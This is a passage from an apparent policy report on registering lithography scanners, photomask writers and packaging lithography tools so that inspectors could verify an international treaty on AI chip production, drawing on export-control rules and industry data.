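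The choice between single-machine and matched-machine overlay decides whether a rule covers the NXT:1980 series, the most common immersion scanners in China. ASML gives the series a matched-machine overlay of 2.5 nm. Graphien's account of which models each rule allowed puts the series' single-machine overlay between 1.5 and 2.4 nm, and it would be about 1.7 nm if the ratio between the two measures were the same as for the NXT:2100i. A limit of 2.4 nm therefore includes the series if it applies to single-machine overlay, but misses it by 0.1 nm if it applies to matched-machine overlay.

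The next table applies several possible limits to the 343 immersion scanners that the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates Chinese companies have acquired from ASML. It assumes that models newer than the 1980 series meet every limit and that the 45 older or unspecified scanners meet none of the overlay limits.

| Rule for immersion scanners | Chinese scanners covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
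| Single-machine overlay of 1.5 nm or less | 28 | 8% |
| Matched-machine overlay of 2.4 nm or less | 28 | 8% |
| Single-machine overlay of 2.4 nm or less | 298 | 87% |
| No overlay limit | 343 | 100% |

The Netherlands began with the narrowest of these lines. Graphien reports that the Dutch rules of June 2023 covered machines with a single-machine overlay under 1.5 nm and a resolution under 45 nm, calculated at K = 0.25. They did not cover the NXT:1980Di until the Netherlands extended them in September 2024. Japan introduced its controls alongside the other two countries.

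The US text of October 2023 controls a machine only if it meets both the resolution and the overlay conditions. If the Dutch conditions work the same way, the Dutch authorities didn't have to ignore their own rules to let ASML export the NXT:1980Di. An old immersion scanner such as the XT:1900i, with an overlay of 4.6 nm, would fall outside both countries' rules. Graphien argues instead that the 45 nm condition banned every immersion scanner on paper and that the Dutch authorities chose not to enforce it.

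### What a fab can do with a scanner below the limit

Graphien's criticism of overlay limits is stronger. A scanner's rated overlay doesn't determine which chips a fab can make, because the fab can reduce the error in several ways:

- It can keep all of a wafer's most difficult layers on one machine.
- It can measure more alignment marks on each wafer and run the scanner more slowly.
- It can measure the error after exposing the resist, strip off the resist if the error is too large, and print the layer again with corrections.

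Each method uses scanner time. Graphien estimates that a fab that had to reprint 30% of its work would need 30% more scanners. A wafer tied to one machine also has to wait if that machine breaks down, though Graphien says ASML's immersion scanners are available more than 97% of the time.

These costs matter to a company that competes on price, but much less to a state building AI chips in secret. If reprinting added 30% to the work, one immersion scanner would need 31 days instead of 24 to supply 10,000 H100-equivalents.

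Graphien concluded in 2023 that allowing sales of the NXT:1980Di did nothing to stop China from making 7 nm chips. It expected the tighter limit of 2.4 nm to block 7 nm and 10 nm logic, but not 14 nm, which needs only double patterning. This forecast is hard to test because SMIC already had many scanners when the limit took effect.

The bureau had a similar problem with memory chips. It had defined advanced DRAM as having a half-pitch (half the distance between neighbouring lines) of 18 nm or less, but makers could pack in more memory without reaching that limit by using more compact cells or stacking chips. In December 2024, the bureau changed the definition to cover DRAM with a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. The density test also covers HBM, which the half-pitch definition had missed.

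An overlay limit for scanners has the same weakness as the half-pitch limit, because engineers can make better chips without improving the specification that the rule limits.

### Scanners that improve after delivery

Export officials assess a scanner before it ships, but its overlay can change later. Graphien explains in *Lithography* (2024) that many of ASML's overlay improvements came from software, for example by correcting errors in a new way or taking more measurements. ASML could therefore bring a scanner in China below a legal performance limit by remotely installing software that makes its overlay worse. It could restore the performance if the rules changed or the owner sold the machine to a company such as TSMC.

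Such a downgrade might be a reasonable compromise for an export control, but it would create a loophole in a registry with an overlay limit of 2.4 nm. An owner could have a scanner's overlay set to 2.5 nm, leave the scanner unregistered and later restore its full performance. Restoring it would require ASML's software or engineers who could write a replacement, but a state planning a secret fab would have good reason to seek out either.

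Owners can also improve the hardware. The independent engineers who rebuild older ASML scanners for Chinese fabs could fit a newer wafer stage or better sensors, which could reduce the overlay error without anyone exporting a complete machine. ASML's own upgrade packages could also reduce a scanner's overlay error from above the limit when it shipped to well below it a few years later.

US rules have expanded to deal with such changes. The lithography entry covers specially designed components as well as whole machines. The December 2024 rule added hardware, software and technical knowledge that would raise a controlled scanner's output by more than 1%. Before that, as Graphien noted, the United States had restricted overlay but not speed. The 2024 rule also covers design software for multi-patterning and some of the separate instruments fabs use to measure overlay.

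Software keys remain a difficulty. The bureau acknowledges that unlocking dormant features with a key can turn an uncontrolled item into a controlled one, but it kept its existing key policies, which differ between categories of goods.

Spare parts are hard to control by scanner model too. Graphien says that most parts fit both restricted and unrestricted scanners, so officials have to know where each part ends up. Graphien also claims that no Chinese company can run these scanners in secret, because ASML accounts for and monitors every one. This claim is less convincing now that some fabs can rebuild machines without ASML.

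A treaty with an overlay limit would have to specify which overlay figure counts. The figure at shipment is easy to look up but soon goes out of date. To find the current figure, inspectors would have to print and measure test wafers, and the owner could adjust the machine to perform badly during the test. A limit based on the best figure a machine could reach with upgrades would cover the whole NXT series, which is most of the immersion class, so the treaty might as well list immersion scanners by class.

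### Capability and chokepoints

The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress that would tighten these controls, takes another approach. In April 2026, Baumgartner, a congressman from Washington State, proposed a new text for the whole bill. *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (Baumgartner, 2026) would have government agencies identify "key chokepoint" equipment within 90 days and review the list every year.

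The agencies would have to devise a test for whether any "country of concern", including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, makes such equipment in high volume and with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. If none of them does, the United States and its allies can still deny them the equipment. Under the text, the agencies would also consider components, such as deep ultraviolet light sources, optics and lasers.

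Allied countries that supply chokepoint equipment would have 240 days to match US controls, with one possible extension of up to 60 days. After that, the United States would apply its own controls to their exports, using its jurisdiction over US parts and technology if necessary. Servicing equipment at key Chinese chip plants would also need a licence. This would close a gap that Graphien identifies in the Dutch system, which licenses goods but not technical services. The Act would expire five years after becoming law.

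The American Enterprise Institute wants similar restrictions, but it bases its case on how many 7 nm-class wafers China's immersion scanners could produce. The table compares a test based on AI chip production with the chokepoint test, using the earlier evidence on Chinese toolmakers. The last two columns are judgements because no agency has yet applied the bill's test.

| Tool class | Comparable Chinese machines | Capability test | Chokepoint test |
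|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | One laboratory prototype | Covered | Covered |
| Immersion ArF | About five planned for 2026 | Covered | Covered for now |
| Dry ArF | On sale, with coarser resolution | Uncertain | Probably covered |
| KrF | Similar resolution, worse overlay | Probably not covered | Uncertain |
| i-line | On sale in small numbers | Not covered | Uncertain |

The two tests give the same result for EUV and, for now, for immersion. The results would differ if Aishengna, the Chinese maker of immersion scanners, began producing good machines in large numbers. Immersion would then stop being a chokepoint, although the scanners could still print AI chips. An export control could reasonably drop immersion scanners at that point, because refusing to sell China something it can make for itself costs ASML money and achieves little.

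A treaty registry would need the opposite rule, because the registry would matter more as China built more of its own scanners. A chokepoint test could also list machines that contribute little to AI chips, only because China struggles to make them.

### What a treaty could borrow

A registry can use a broader definition than an export control can, because covering an extra machine costs much less. ASML may lose a sale worth about €79 million if an export rule covers one immersion scanner too many, whereas the same mistake in a registry means inspectors spend an extra hour at the machine twice a year, which costs about €3,000 at the rates estimated earlier. A treaty therefore has little reason to separate newer immersion scanners from older ones.

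Because the parties to a treaty would have agreed to the same limits for themselves, they wouldn't need a list of countries of concern or rules covering foreign-made machines that contain US parts. But treaty inspectors need a definition that still works after decades of upgrades and resales, whereas a US export official mainly needs to know what a machine can do when it is sold.

The resolution formula can provide one. It depends on the wavelength and the lens, which inspectors can check without running the machine. It also applies equally to an ASML scanner and to one from a new Chinese maker. With K fixed at 0.25, drafters could choose how many classes to include by changing one number:

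| Limit on calculated feature size | What it covers besides EUV | Smallest aperture covered in the class it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | Immersion ArF | 1.07 |
| 60 nm | Immersion and most modern dry ArF | 0.80 |
| 80 nm | All of the above and many KrF machines | 0.78 |

A limit of 60 nm excludes every KrF machine that works in air, and a limit of 80 nm excludes every i-line machine. The wider limits would miss some older machines with small lenses, so a treaty meant to cover every dry ArF or KrF machine should name the wavelength instead. The definition should also refer to the largest aperture the lens allows. Graphien notes that software can restrict the aperture, so an owner could otherwise take an immersion scanner off the list by changing a setting.

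A purely optical definition would leave out nanoimprint machines, which press a template into the resist, and electron-beam machines that draw patterns directly on the wafer. The US rules have separate entries for imprint machines that can produce features of 45 nm or less, and for electron-beam machines with a beam no wider than 15 nm or an overlay error below 27 nm. A registry that only named the five tool classes would miss these machines, so the registry needs similar entries.

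Drafters should also be careful with the words "capable of". In 2023, the bureau replaced them with narrower phrases, such as "designed for", in several entries for equipment that deposits films on wafers, because it worried that the original wording would cover tools for making older chips. The MIRI draft's definition of AI chip manufacturing equipment has the same problem if it refers to what a machine could be used for.

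Overlay would be more useful as information in the registry than as a condition for listing. Each entry could record single-machine and matched-machine overlay figures, with the date and software version, and owners could update them after every upgrade. Inspectors could then see which immersion scanners were best suited to multi-patterning. If production data from a scanner rated at 2.5 nm showed errors of 1.5 nm, inspectors would have reason to ask who had upgraded it.

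## Registering photomask writers and mask shops

A scanner can't print a chip without a set of photomasks, and the machines that draw masks are much scarcer than scanners. Drafters might therefore hope to track a few hundred mask writers instead of thousands of scanners.

### How a mask shop makes a mask

A photomask for a DUV scanner is a quartz plate about 15 cm square with a patterned film that blocks light. An EUV mask reflects light instead, from a stack of thin molybdenum and silicon layers. Photronics' *Form 10-K*, the 2025 annual report of an American mask maker, describes the usual steps:

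1. The shop converts the customer's design data into instructions for a writing machine.
2. The writer exposes the pattern on a blank plate coated with resist.
3. The shop develops the resist and etches the pattern into the plate's surface film.
4. Inspection machines look for defects and compare the mask with the design data.
5. The shop repairs any defects, cleans the mask and, if required, fits a pellicle, a thin clear membrane that keeps dust off the pattern.
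6. After a final inspection, it ships the mask.

The first step takes heavy computing, since software must distort the pattern in advance to offset the scanner's blurring of small shapes. In a 2018 industry survey reported by the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest, this preparation took 19 hours for masks with design rules of 11 to 15 nm. Advanced shops repair masks with either an electron beam or a tiny tip that scrapes away unwanted material, according to the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering. Photronics typically ships masks between one day and three weeks after an order, though some take two or three months.

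### Laser, single-beam and multi-beam writers

Laser writers typically produce most of the world's masks, according to Semiconductor Digest. Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask/Lithography Issues For Mature Nodes* explains that mask shops use laser writers for the less demanding layers and electron beams for the critical ones.

A single-beam electron writer shapes its beam into a small rectangle and writes the pattern onto the plate one shape at a time, so an intricate pattern takes longer. A multi-beam writer splits a wide beam into hundreds of thousands of narrow ones and switches each on and off as the plate moves beneath them. Its writing time depends on the area of the mask, not on how intricate the pattern is. Trojer, Löschner and Platzgummer (2026), in *Electron Multibeam Mask Writing for Leading-Edge Chip Manufacturing*, describe a 590,000-beam machine, the newest from their company,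 IMS Nanofabrication of Austria.

| Type of writer | Masks it suits | Time to write one mask |
|---|---|---|
| Laser | Coarser layers | A few hours (estimate) |
| Single-beam | Critical DUV layers | 8.3 hours on average in 2018, days for the most complex |
| Multi-beam | EUV layers and complex DUV layers | 7–12 hours |

The single-beam average comes from the 2018 survey. The multi-beam time comes from Tekscend Photomask (2024), which says its new IMS machine in Dresden cut the time to write complex masks from several days to 7–12 hours.

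In the *12th eBeam initiative survey* (Fujimura and Willis, 2024), 95% of the industry experts questioned agreed that EUV masks need multi-beam writers. Willis, in *eBeam Initiative*, says that single-beam writers couldn't meet EUV's resolution requirements. Trojer and colleagues also say that older electron-beam writers have reached fundamental limits in both productivity and pattern fidelity. They estimate that multi-beam writers are more than ten times faster on EUV masks for 2 nm chips. If a multi-beam writer takes 10 hours to write a mask, a single-beam writer would take more than four days. At that speed, writing the 14 or so EUV masks for a 5 nm chip would take about two months. A state in no hurry could accept that, provided the masks were good enough.

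DUV masks are easier to write. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Inside Photomask Writing*, an executive of the Japanese maker NuFlare said its single-beam machines could sufficiently cover the 7 nm node. Willis describes software that speeds up single-beam writers by drawing complex shapes with fewer, overlapping shots. Laser writers may also be suitable for more masks. Semiconductor Engineering reports a 2025 study in which masks from a laser writer and a single-beam writer performed very similarly, though this is probably more relevant to older chips than to 7 nm ones.

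### The size of the industry

The best public count of mask writers dates from 2018, when Toppan Photomasks (now Tekscend) told Semiconductor Engineering that about 375 were in operation, split evenly between laser and electron-beam writers.

Shops have bought many more since then. The Swedish company Mycronic had orders for 40 new laser writers by April 2023, according to Willis. The market-research firm QYResearch puts 2022 sales of multi-beam writers at $647 million, with IMS earning 74% of that and NuFlare the rest. Assuming each machine cost $30–60 million, shops bought 11 to 22 that year. If sales were slower in earlier years and have stayed near the 2022 level since, there were roughly 70 to 140 multi-beam writers at the end of 2025. Allowing for other new machines and for retirements, the total for all types of writer is perhaps 450 to 650.

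| Equipment | Estimated machines | Estimated sites | Main makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-beam mask writers | 70–140 | 20–30 | IMS, NuFlare |
| All mask writers | 450–650 | 50–110 | IMS, NuFlare, JEOL, Applied Materials, Mycronic |
| EUV scanners | 250–310 | 15–25 | ASML |
| Immersion scanners | 1,400–2,000 | 60–120 | ASML, Nikon |
| All scanners | 9,000–15,000 | 400–1,000 | ASML, Nikon, Canon, SMEE |

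The world therefore has about one mask writer for every 20 scanners. The estimate of how many sites have mask writers assumes five to ten machines per shop. The estimate for multi-beam writers is a guess based on the small number of companies that make advanced masks.

Some mask shops are independent, and others belong to chipmakers. The largest independents are Photronics, Tekscend and Dai Nippon Printing (DNP). Photronics has 11 plants and had about 636 customers in 2025, including makers of display screens. Intel, Micron, Samsung and TSMC have their own shops. According to Semiconductor Engineering, chipmakers' shops accounted for 65% of the market in 2017, up from 31% in 2013. But Photronics says work has recently been moving back to the independents.

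Chipmakers prefer to make advanced masks in-house so they can adjust the mask and the printing process together. The shop making masks for an AI processor will therefore often belong to the company that prints the chips. Inspectors could visit both on one trip, but the shop's records would be a weaker check on the fab than an independent supplier's would be.

### Every chip design needs a mask set

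One reason to register mask writers is that no fab can mass-produce a chip without masks. The one technical exception is direct writing, in which an electron beam draws on the wafer itself. Laser Focus World's *Vistec Showcases Momentum in E-Beam Lithography for Photonics and Advanced Semiconductor Applications* (2026) describes a machine sold to the University of Tokyo that can both write masks and draw on wafers.

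Direct writing is too slow for a secret AI chip programme. A multi-beam writer needs about 10 hours to cover the patterned area of a mask, which is about 137 cm². A 300 mm wafer has five times that area, so one layer on one wafer would take about 50 hours at the same rate. Making 10,000 H100-equivalents with dies like those of Huawei's Ascend 950 takes about 800 wafers. If each wafer had 12 critical layers, one machine would need more than 50 years to draw them all.

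A secret fab therefore needs masks, but one set may be enough. Each mask would have to expose 800 wafers to reach 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 8,000 to reach 100,000. Masks in ordinary fabs probably expose similar numbers of wafers. Eleven mask makers produced about 600,000 masks in the year to June 2019, and Harchandani's figures imply that the world's fabs process about 134 million wafers a year. If each wafer is exposed 30 times, the average mask exposes several thousand wafers. This average could be quite inaccurate, because the figures come from different years and leave out some mask makers. It also isn't an upper limit, because fabs retire many masks when they stop making a product, not when the masks wear out.

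Counting masks shows how many designs a fab can print, but not how many chips it can produce. Wasil and colleagues propose a machine count for scanners that has no equivalent for masks.

Masks are also easy to hide. A 7 nm set of 87 plates weighs about 28 kg without its protective cases and would fit in a car. It is also cheap for a state programme. Semiconductor Engineering cites analysts' estimates of $5–8 million for a 7 nm set in 2018. If an $8 million set were used to make 10,000 H100-equivalents, the masks would cost $800 per chip, compared with about $30,000 for an H100.

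Mask sets made before a treaty would remain usable, and a state that expected a treaty could order spares. An old set works well only with the manufacturing process it was designed for, because the corrections in its pattern depend on the scanner's optics and the fab's resist. A secret fab would have to copy that process, but a state whose chipmakers already used it could send their engineers along with the masks.

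### Advanced writers are few

A registry of mask writers would have to include single-beam machines as well as multi-beam ones, just as a scanner registry has to include immersion tools. Fabs have already made AI processors at 7 nm without EUV, and single-beam machines can write the masks for them. Multi-beam writers are scarce, and only two companies make them. Registering 70 to 140 of them would cover nearly all the useful machines if every dangerous chip needed EUV masks.

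One missing single-beam writer could be enough for a state to write its own masks. At the 2018 average of 8.3 hours per mask, the machine could write all 87 masks for a 7 nm chip in a month. If the 44 or so immersion masks were complex enough to take two days each, the set would take about three and a half months. The state would also need machines to inspect and repair the masks, since an unnoticed defect would print in every exposure.

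A violator might not need a secret mask shop, because a multi-beam writer in a declared shop could make the 14 EUV masks for an extra 5 nm set in about six days. Over six months of continuous work, the same machine could write more than 400 masks, so the extra set would be about 3% of its output. The shop could report the extra masks as rejects. In a 2018 survey, 28% of EUV masks failed, although the share is probably lower now. To prevent this, inspectors would have to keep every rejected mask under seal or watch the shop destroy it.

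### Mask data can show what a chip is

Mask data could help inspectors distinguish AI chips from other chips, which scanner records don't. A scanner's exposure count is the same whether the fab is printing phone chips or AI chips, while the design data contains the complete layout of each layer. An inspector could measure the die and look for large blocks of repeated arithmetic circuits and connections for high-bandwidth memory.

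The If Anyone Builds It website, which explains the same draft treaty as Scher and colleagues, argues that AI chips are easy to distinguish by their memory capacity and matrix-multiplication circuits. That is probably true of Nvidia's current products, but it is less true of a chip designed to avoid attention. Google's first TPU had no HBM, and Epoch AI expects half of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2026 to use slower memory. Phone processors also contain matrix circuits. Inspectors would need a threshold for computing performance, and they would have to estimate each chip's performance from its layout.

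Someone who has the data may still not recognise the chip. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* says that fabs had substantial difficulty detecting when customers misrepresented the performance of their designs. TSMC, for example, must have had the layout of the Ascend dies that Huawei reportedly obtained from it in violation of export controls. Treaty inspectors would look for AI chips more deliberately than a supplier serving a paying customer, but they would know less about the designs.

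Secrecy is another obstacle. Photronics receives its customers' designs in confidence, and the layout of a leading AI processor is one of its designer's most valuable secrets. The designer might accept inspectors viewing it on an isolated computer at the mask shop, but not an international archive of every layout. Limiting the review to a few features, such as the area of the arithmetic blocks and the number of memory connections, would reveal less. The inspectors would still need assurance that the file they saw was the one the shop used to make the masks.

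### Export controls and China's supply of masks

US export controls cover mask writers, some masks and the blank plates for EUV masks. Westcon-Comstor's *Annex A*, an IT distributor's copy of part of the control list, shows the wording from before the revision of October 2023. The strict entry, 3B001, covered a machine for mask making if it steered a focused electron, ion or laser beam and met either of these conditions:

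- Its beam spot was less than 65 nm wide and it placed patterns with an error of less than 17 nm.
- It placed a second layer on the mask with an overlay error of less than 23 nm.

The scanner shrinks the image, so an error of 17 nm on the mask becomes about 4 nm on the wafer. The broader entry 3B991 covered less precise equipment, including some inspection and repair tools and laser writers that could draw lines finer than 2.5 micrometres.

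In early 2023, SemiAnalysis wrote that mask-related tools had "zero restrictions". It was criticising the agreement between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, so the claim is compatible with the US list. It does point to a weakness, because the leading makers of electron-beam writers are in Austria and Japan, where US rules have limited reach unless those governments adopt similar ones.

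China can already obtain masks for 7 nm-class chips. SemiAnalysis reports that SMIC has run tens of thousands of wafers of Huawei's AI processors on its N+2 and N+3 processes, which requires full mask sets. Foreign companies also make masks in China. Photronics has two plants there and a joint venture with DNP in Xiamen. A Toppan executive described two plants in Shanghai in an older interview, Semiconductor Engineering's *Insider's Guide To Photomasks*. One made masks for chips at about 250 nm, and the newer one made them for 90 nm and could be extended to 65 nm.

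There is much less public evidence about Chinese-made writers. If Chinese mask shops still depend on machines from abroad, delivery records from IMS, NuFlare and JEOL would cover most of China's electron-beam writers. Those records could become more useful as China builds its own immersion scanners, which will also need masks. But a list of imported writers would lose its value if China learned to build its own, and those would only need to be good enough to make DUV masks.

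### Replacement, supplement or cross-check

A treaty could use mask records instead of a scanner registry, add mask writers to the registry, or use masks only to check the chip designs that companies declare. The table uses the same assumptions as for scanners to estimate the cost of inspecting mask shops.

| Role | What inspectors would track | Inspector-days a year | Yearly cost | What they would miss |
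|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 550 writers in 80 shops | 780 | €9m | Old sets, and extra sets that declared shops hide |
| Narrow supplement | 105 multi-beam writers in 25 shops | 230 | €3m | Most DUV masks, which don't need these writers |
| Cross-check | A sample of declared mask sets | 200 | €2m | Sets that nobody declares |

The first option would save about €6 million a year compared with inspecting EUV and immersion scanners. The saving isn't worth it, because a state with one old mask set could then move any number of scanners to a secret fab without inspectors noticing.

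Adding mask writers to a scanner registry is more defensible. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify AI treaties, argues that tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips would strengthen controls on fabs as a treaty's limit on computing falls. Mask writers would cost little to add, particularly where the mask shop is next to a fab that inspectors already visit. But they would add little protection, because a state that had managed to hide several scanners would need only one mask writer as well, or a month of cheating in a declared mask shop.

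The narrow version would cover even less. Multi-beam writers matter most for EUV masks, which are useful only to a state that also has an EUV scanner, and the registry would already track those scanners.

Masks are most useful as a cross-check. Baker considers an agreement under which every advanced AI chip must have certain design features, including a unique identifier. Inspectors could look for the required circuits once in the design data, before the fab prints thousands of chips. The check could work as follows:

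1. The designer declares a new AI chip, and inspectors examine its layout at the mask shop.
2. They record a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.
3. The shop writes the masks and compares them with the same file, as it would anyway, while an inspector watches a sample of the comparisons.
4. The fab records which mask its scanners use for each exposure, and inspectors match those records with the declared set.

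The declared mask set would also help inspectors interpret exposure counts without seeing the fab's full production logs, because it would show roughly how many exposures each wafer needs on each class of scanner.

Scher and Thiergart propose that companies document every transfer and storage of components in the AI chip supply chain. Extending those records to masks would show when a mask set moved from one fab to another. The draft by Scher and colleagues doesn't clearly provide for this. Its monitoring of chip production starts with fabrication, so it would cover mask shops only if the treaty's annex named them as part of production or named masks as a "key input".

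The workload should be manageable because few companies can afford advanced designs. Toppan counted fewer than 100 new mask sets for the 10, 7 and 5 nm nodes in 2017, compared with about 2,000 at 65 nm and above. The table is based on an assumed 500 advanced sets a year today, with inspectors reviewing one in five for two days each. Customers sometimes need the first few masks within 24 hours of sending the data, so inspectors could let the shop start writing immediately and finish their review while the fab processed its first wafers, which can take months.

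A layout also can't show how the maker will configure the finished chip. A company could sell the same die in restricted and unrestricted versions by switching off some processing blocks, as Nvidia does on its H100s. Inspectors would still need to test a sample of finished chips, but they could use the layout to find the most each die could do.

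## Lithography tools used in chip packaging

A finished processor die can't work as an AI accelerator until a packaging plant connects it to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and those connections require more lithography. The plant prints the wires between the processor and the HBM on an interposer of silicon or polymer. HBM makers also use lithography to print the vertical connections that join memory dies into a stack.

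### Three versions of CoWoS

The name of TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS, stands for "chip on wafer on substrate". TSMC attaches dies to a wafer that holds only wiring, cuts up the wafer, and mounts each piece on a substrate, the small board at the bottom of the package. TSMC's *CoWoS* describes three versions. The tool classes in the last column below are inferred from the line widths, since TSMC doesn't name its machines.

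| Version | What joins the dies | Finest lines | Size | Tool class that can print it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS-S | One silicon interposer | Under 1 µm | Up to 2,700 mm² | i-line or KrF |
| CoWoS-R | Copper wires in polymer | 2 µm, at a 4 µm pitch | Can exceed 2,700 mm² | i-line |
| CoWoS-L | Small silicon bridges set in a moulded layer | Under 1 µm in the bridges, wider elsewhere | Can exceed 2,700 mm² | i-line or KrF for the bridges, i-line for the rest |

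An i-line machine with a resolution of 400 nm can print the wires of a basic silicon interposer, which are just under a micrometre wide. AnandTech's *3DFabric* says that plants often make silicon interposers on a 65 nm process, but that doesn't mean a basic interposer needs dry ArF scanners, because it has no transistors and its wires are several times coarser than the finest features of a 65 nm chip. The capacitors that TSMC builds into some interposers may need KrF.

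CoWoS-L exists because a single defect can ruin a large silicon interposer. Small bridges are easier to make without defects, and the plant can discard a bad one before assembly. Packages are also outgrowing single interposers. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*, TSMC already mass-produces packages 5.5 times the size of a scanner's standard field and plans 14-field packages of about 12,000 mm² for 2028.

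### Building the memory stack

HBM makers start with finished DRAM wafers, or add the first of these steps partway through making them:

1. They print openings a few micrometres wide, etch deep holes and fill them with copper. These are through-silicon vias, the vertical wires of the stack.
2. They grind the back of the wafer until the copper shows.
3. They print openings in thick resist and fill them with copper and solder to form bumps, usually tens of micrometres apart.
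4. They cut the wafer into dies, stack the dies and join the bumps with heat and pressure.

The first and third steps need lithography, but i-line has fine enough resolution for both. Thomasnet's *Back-End Semiconductor Lithography Tool Meets 3D Packaging Needs* describes an older Canon stepper that can print bumps faster by adding a second, longer wavelength from its mercury lamp. The longer wavelength reduces sharpness, but bumps are so coarse that this doesn't matter.

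Hybrid bonding replaces solder bumps with copper pads that fuse directly, which allows far more connections. IO+'s *ASML goes beyond EUV and focuses on packaging* (2026) puts the maximum at a million per square millimetre. At that density, there is one connection every micrometre, and the pads are perhaps half a micrometre wide. Canon's packaging steppers, which print features down to 0.8 µm, couldn't print such pads, but ASML's XT:260 or an ordinary i-line or KrF scanner from a chip plant could. Even the densest hybrid bonding therefore wouldn't require immersion or EUV lithography.

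Placing the dies is harder. A plant must polish both surfaces almost perfectly flat, and a bonding machine must line up the pads before they touch. In *ASML patents point to a hybrid bonder*, Hsiao (2026) names the Dutch company Besi as the leader in hybrid bonders and reports that SemiAnalysis found patent filings suggesting that ASML is developing one.

### The machines and their makers

Packaging machines have to expose thick resist on wafers that are often warped, so depth of focus matters more than resolution. Depth of focus falls with the square of the numerical aperture, so a packaging stepper with an aperture of 0.24 has about seven times the depth of a chip-plant i-line scanner with an aperture of 0.65. Packaging machines also have larger fields, so one exposure can cover most or all of an interposer.

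The specifications below come from ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:260*, Canon's *FPA-5520iV / HR Option / LF Option / LF2 Option* and *FPA-5510iX*, and Asia Electronics Industry's *Ushio to Step up Line With New 1.5μm Stepper*. The exceptions are the ASML tool's field size and overlay, which come from Tom's Hardware.

| Machine | Resolution | Field | Overlay | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML XT:260 | 0.4 µm | 52 × 66 mm | 35 nm | Packaging, image sensors, displays |
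| Canon FPA-5520iV | 1.5 µm | 52 × 34 mm | 150 nm | Packaging |
| Canon FPA-5520iV, LF2 version | 0.8 µm | 52 × 68 mm | 100 nm | Large packages |
| Canon FPA-5510iX | 0.5 µm | 52 × 56 mm | 50 nm | Chip plants |
| Ushio UX-59113 | 1.5 µm | At least 100 × 100 mm | Not given | Packaging |

The FPA-5510iX, which Canon sells to chip plants, has finer resolution and better overlay than the company's packaging models. But a registry couldn't separate packaging machines from other i-line machines by performance, and ASML sells the XT:260 for both packaging and other i-line work.

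Some packaging machines use no mask and instead draw the pattern directly from a computer file. They can adjust the pattern to each wafer, which helps when dies have shifted slightly during moulding. EV Group, an Austrian toolmaker, sells a maskless machine for high-volume packaging and image sensors. Nikon had received the first order for its DSP-100, a maskless machine that also handles large substrates, by May 2026, according to its *Q&A of Financial Results for the Year Ended March 31, 2026* (2026). A registry that covered only scanners and steppers would exclude maskless machines, which also leave no mask records for inspectors to check.

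Some of these machines are built to expose rectangular panels, which suit very large packages better than round wafers do. If a 14-field package is a square about 110 mm on each side, a 300 mm wafer fits at most three. A common panel size, 510 × 515 mm, fits 16 and has less than four times the wafer's area.

Packaging lithography has far more suppliers than EUV. Raaijmakers (2025) counts about ten in *ASML's XT260 i-line scanner set to become most advanced litho system*. The market-research seller GII Research estimates that the 2025 market is worth $1.12 billion and that the three largest suppliers hold 71% of it. Makers don't publish prices, but if a machine costs $3–6 million, the market would be roughly 190 to 370 machines a year.

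China already makes its own lithography tools for chip packaging. TrendForce reports that AMIES, a Shanghai company spun off from SMEE, claims 35% of the world market and about 90% of China's. AMIES announced its 500th stepper in August 2025, though that count probably includes machines SMEE built before the split. Some of the steppers may serve other purposes, but the total shipped still exceeds the number of EUV scanners in the world.

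Other makers are selling more too. Techzine's *First ASML scanner for advanced packaging delivered* reports that ASML announced its first XT:260 delivery with its third-quarter results in 2025. The American company Veeco had recently received more than $35 million in orders for its AP300 packaging machines, according to Evertiq's *Veeco taps into AI-driven demand with $35M AP300 lithography orders* (2025). Canon's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) reports strong sales of packaging machines.

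### Lithography isn't the bottleneck

Packaging is one of the most supply-constrained steps in AI chip production. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS packaging capacity "extremely tight" in July 2026 (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). The research firm Counterpoint estimates the gap between supply and demand at about 20% in 2026 and 10% in 2027 (Asianet Newsable, *TSMC Taps GlobalFoundries In $2B AI Chip Deal*).

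The capacity figures suggest that packaging machines are not scarce enough to be worth registering. The table combines estimates from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026), and TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS*. All of these estimates rest on industry or press reports, not company accounts. EMIB-T is Intel's rival to CoWoS.

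| Wafers a month | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS, Tom's Hardware | Over 106,000 | 227,000 (target) | Not given |
| CoWoS, Chen | Not given | At least 200,000 | Not given |
| CoWoS, TecnoAndroid | 130,000 at year's end | Not given | 260,000 at year's end |
| Intel EMIB-T, TecnoAndroid | Not given | 15,000–20,000 | 40,000–45,000 |

The XT:260 processes 270 wafers an hour, which ASML says is up to four times as fast as existing machines. If each CoWoS wafer needs ten exposures for its vias, wires and bumps, about six XT:260s at 90% uptime could do all the lithography for 106,000 wafers a month. At a quarter of the speed, it would take 24 machines. Thick resist would slow them down, since ASML rates the XT:260 at a dose of 340 mJ/cm² and Canon has quoted a test at 1,000 mJ/cm². Even if TSMC needed 100 older machines, that would be only a fifth of the number AMIES has shipped.

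The shortage must therefore lie mostly elsewhere. Making interposers takes cleanroom space and etching and plating equipment as well as lithography. TSMC is short of this capacity, so in October 2026 it agreed to have the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries make silicon interposers for it in New York State from 2028. GlobalFoundries no longer develops leading-edge processes, which is further evidence that interposers don't need advanced scanners.

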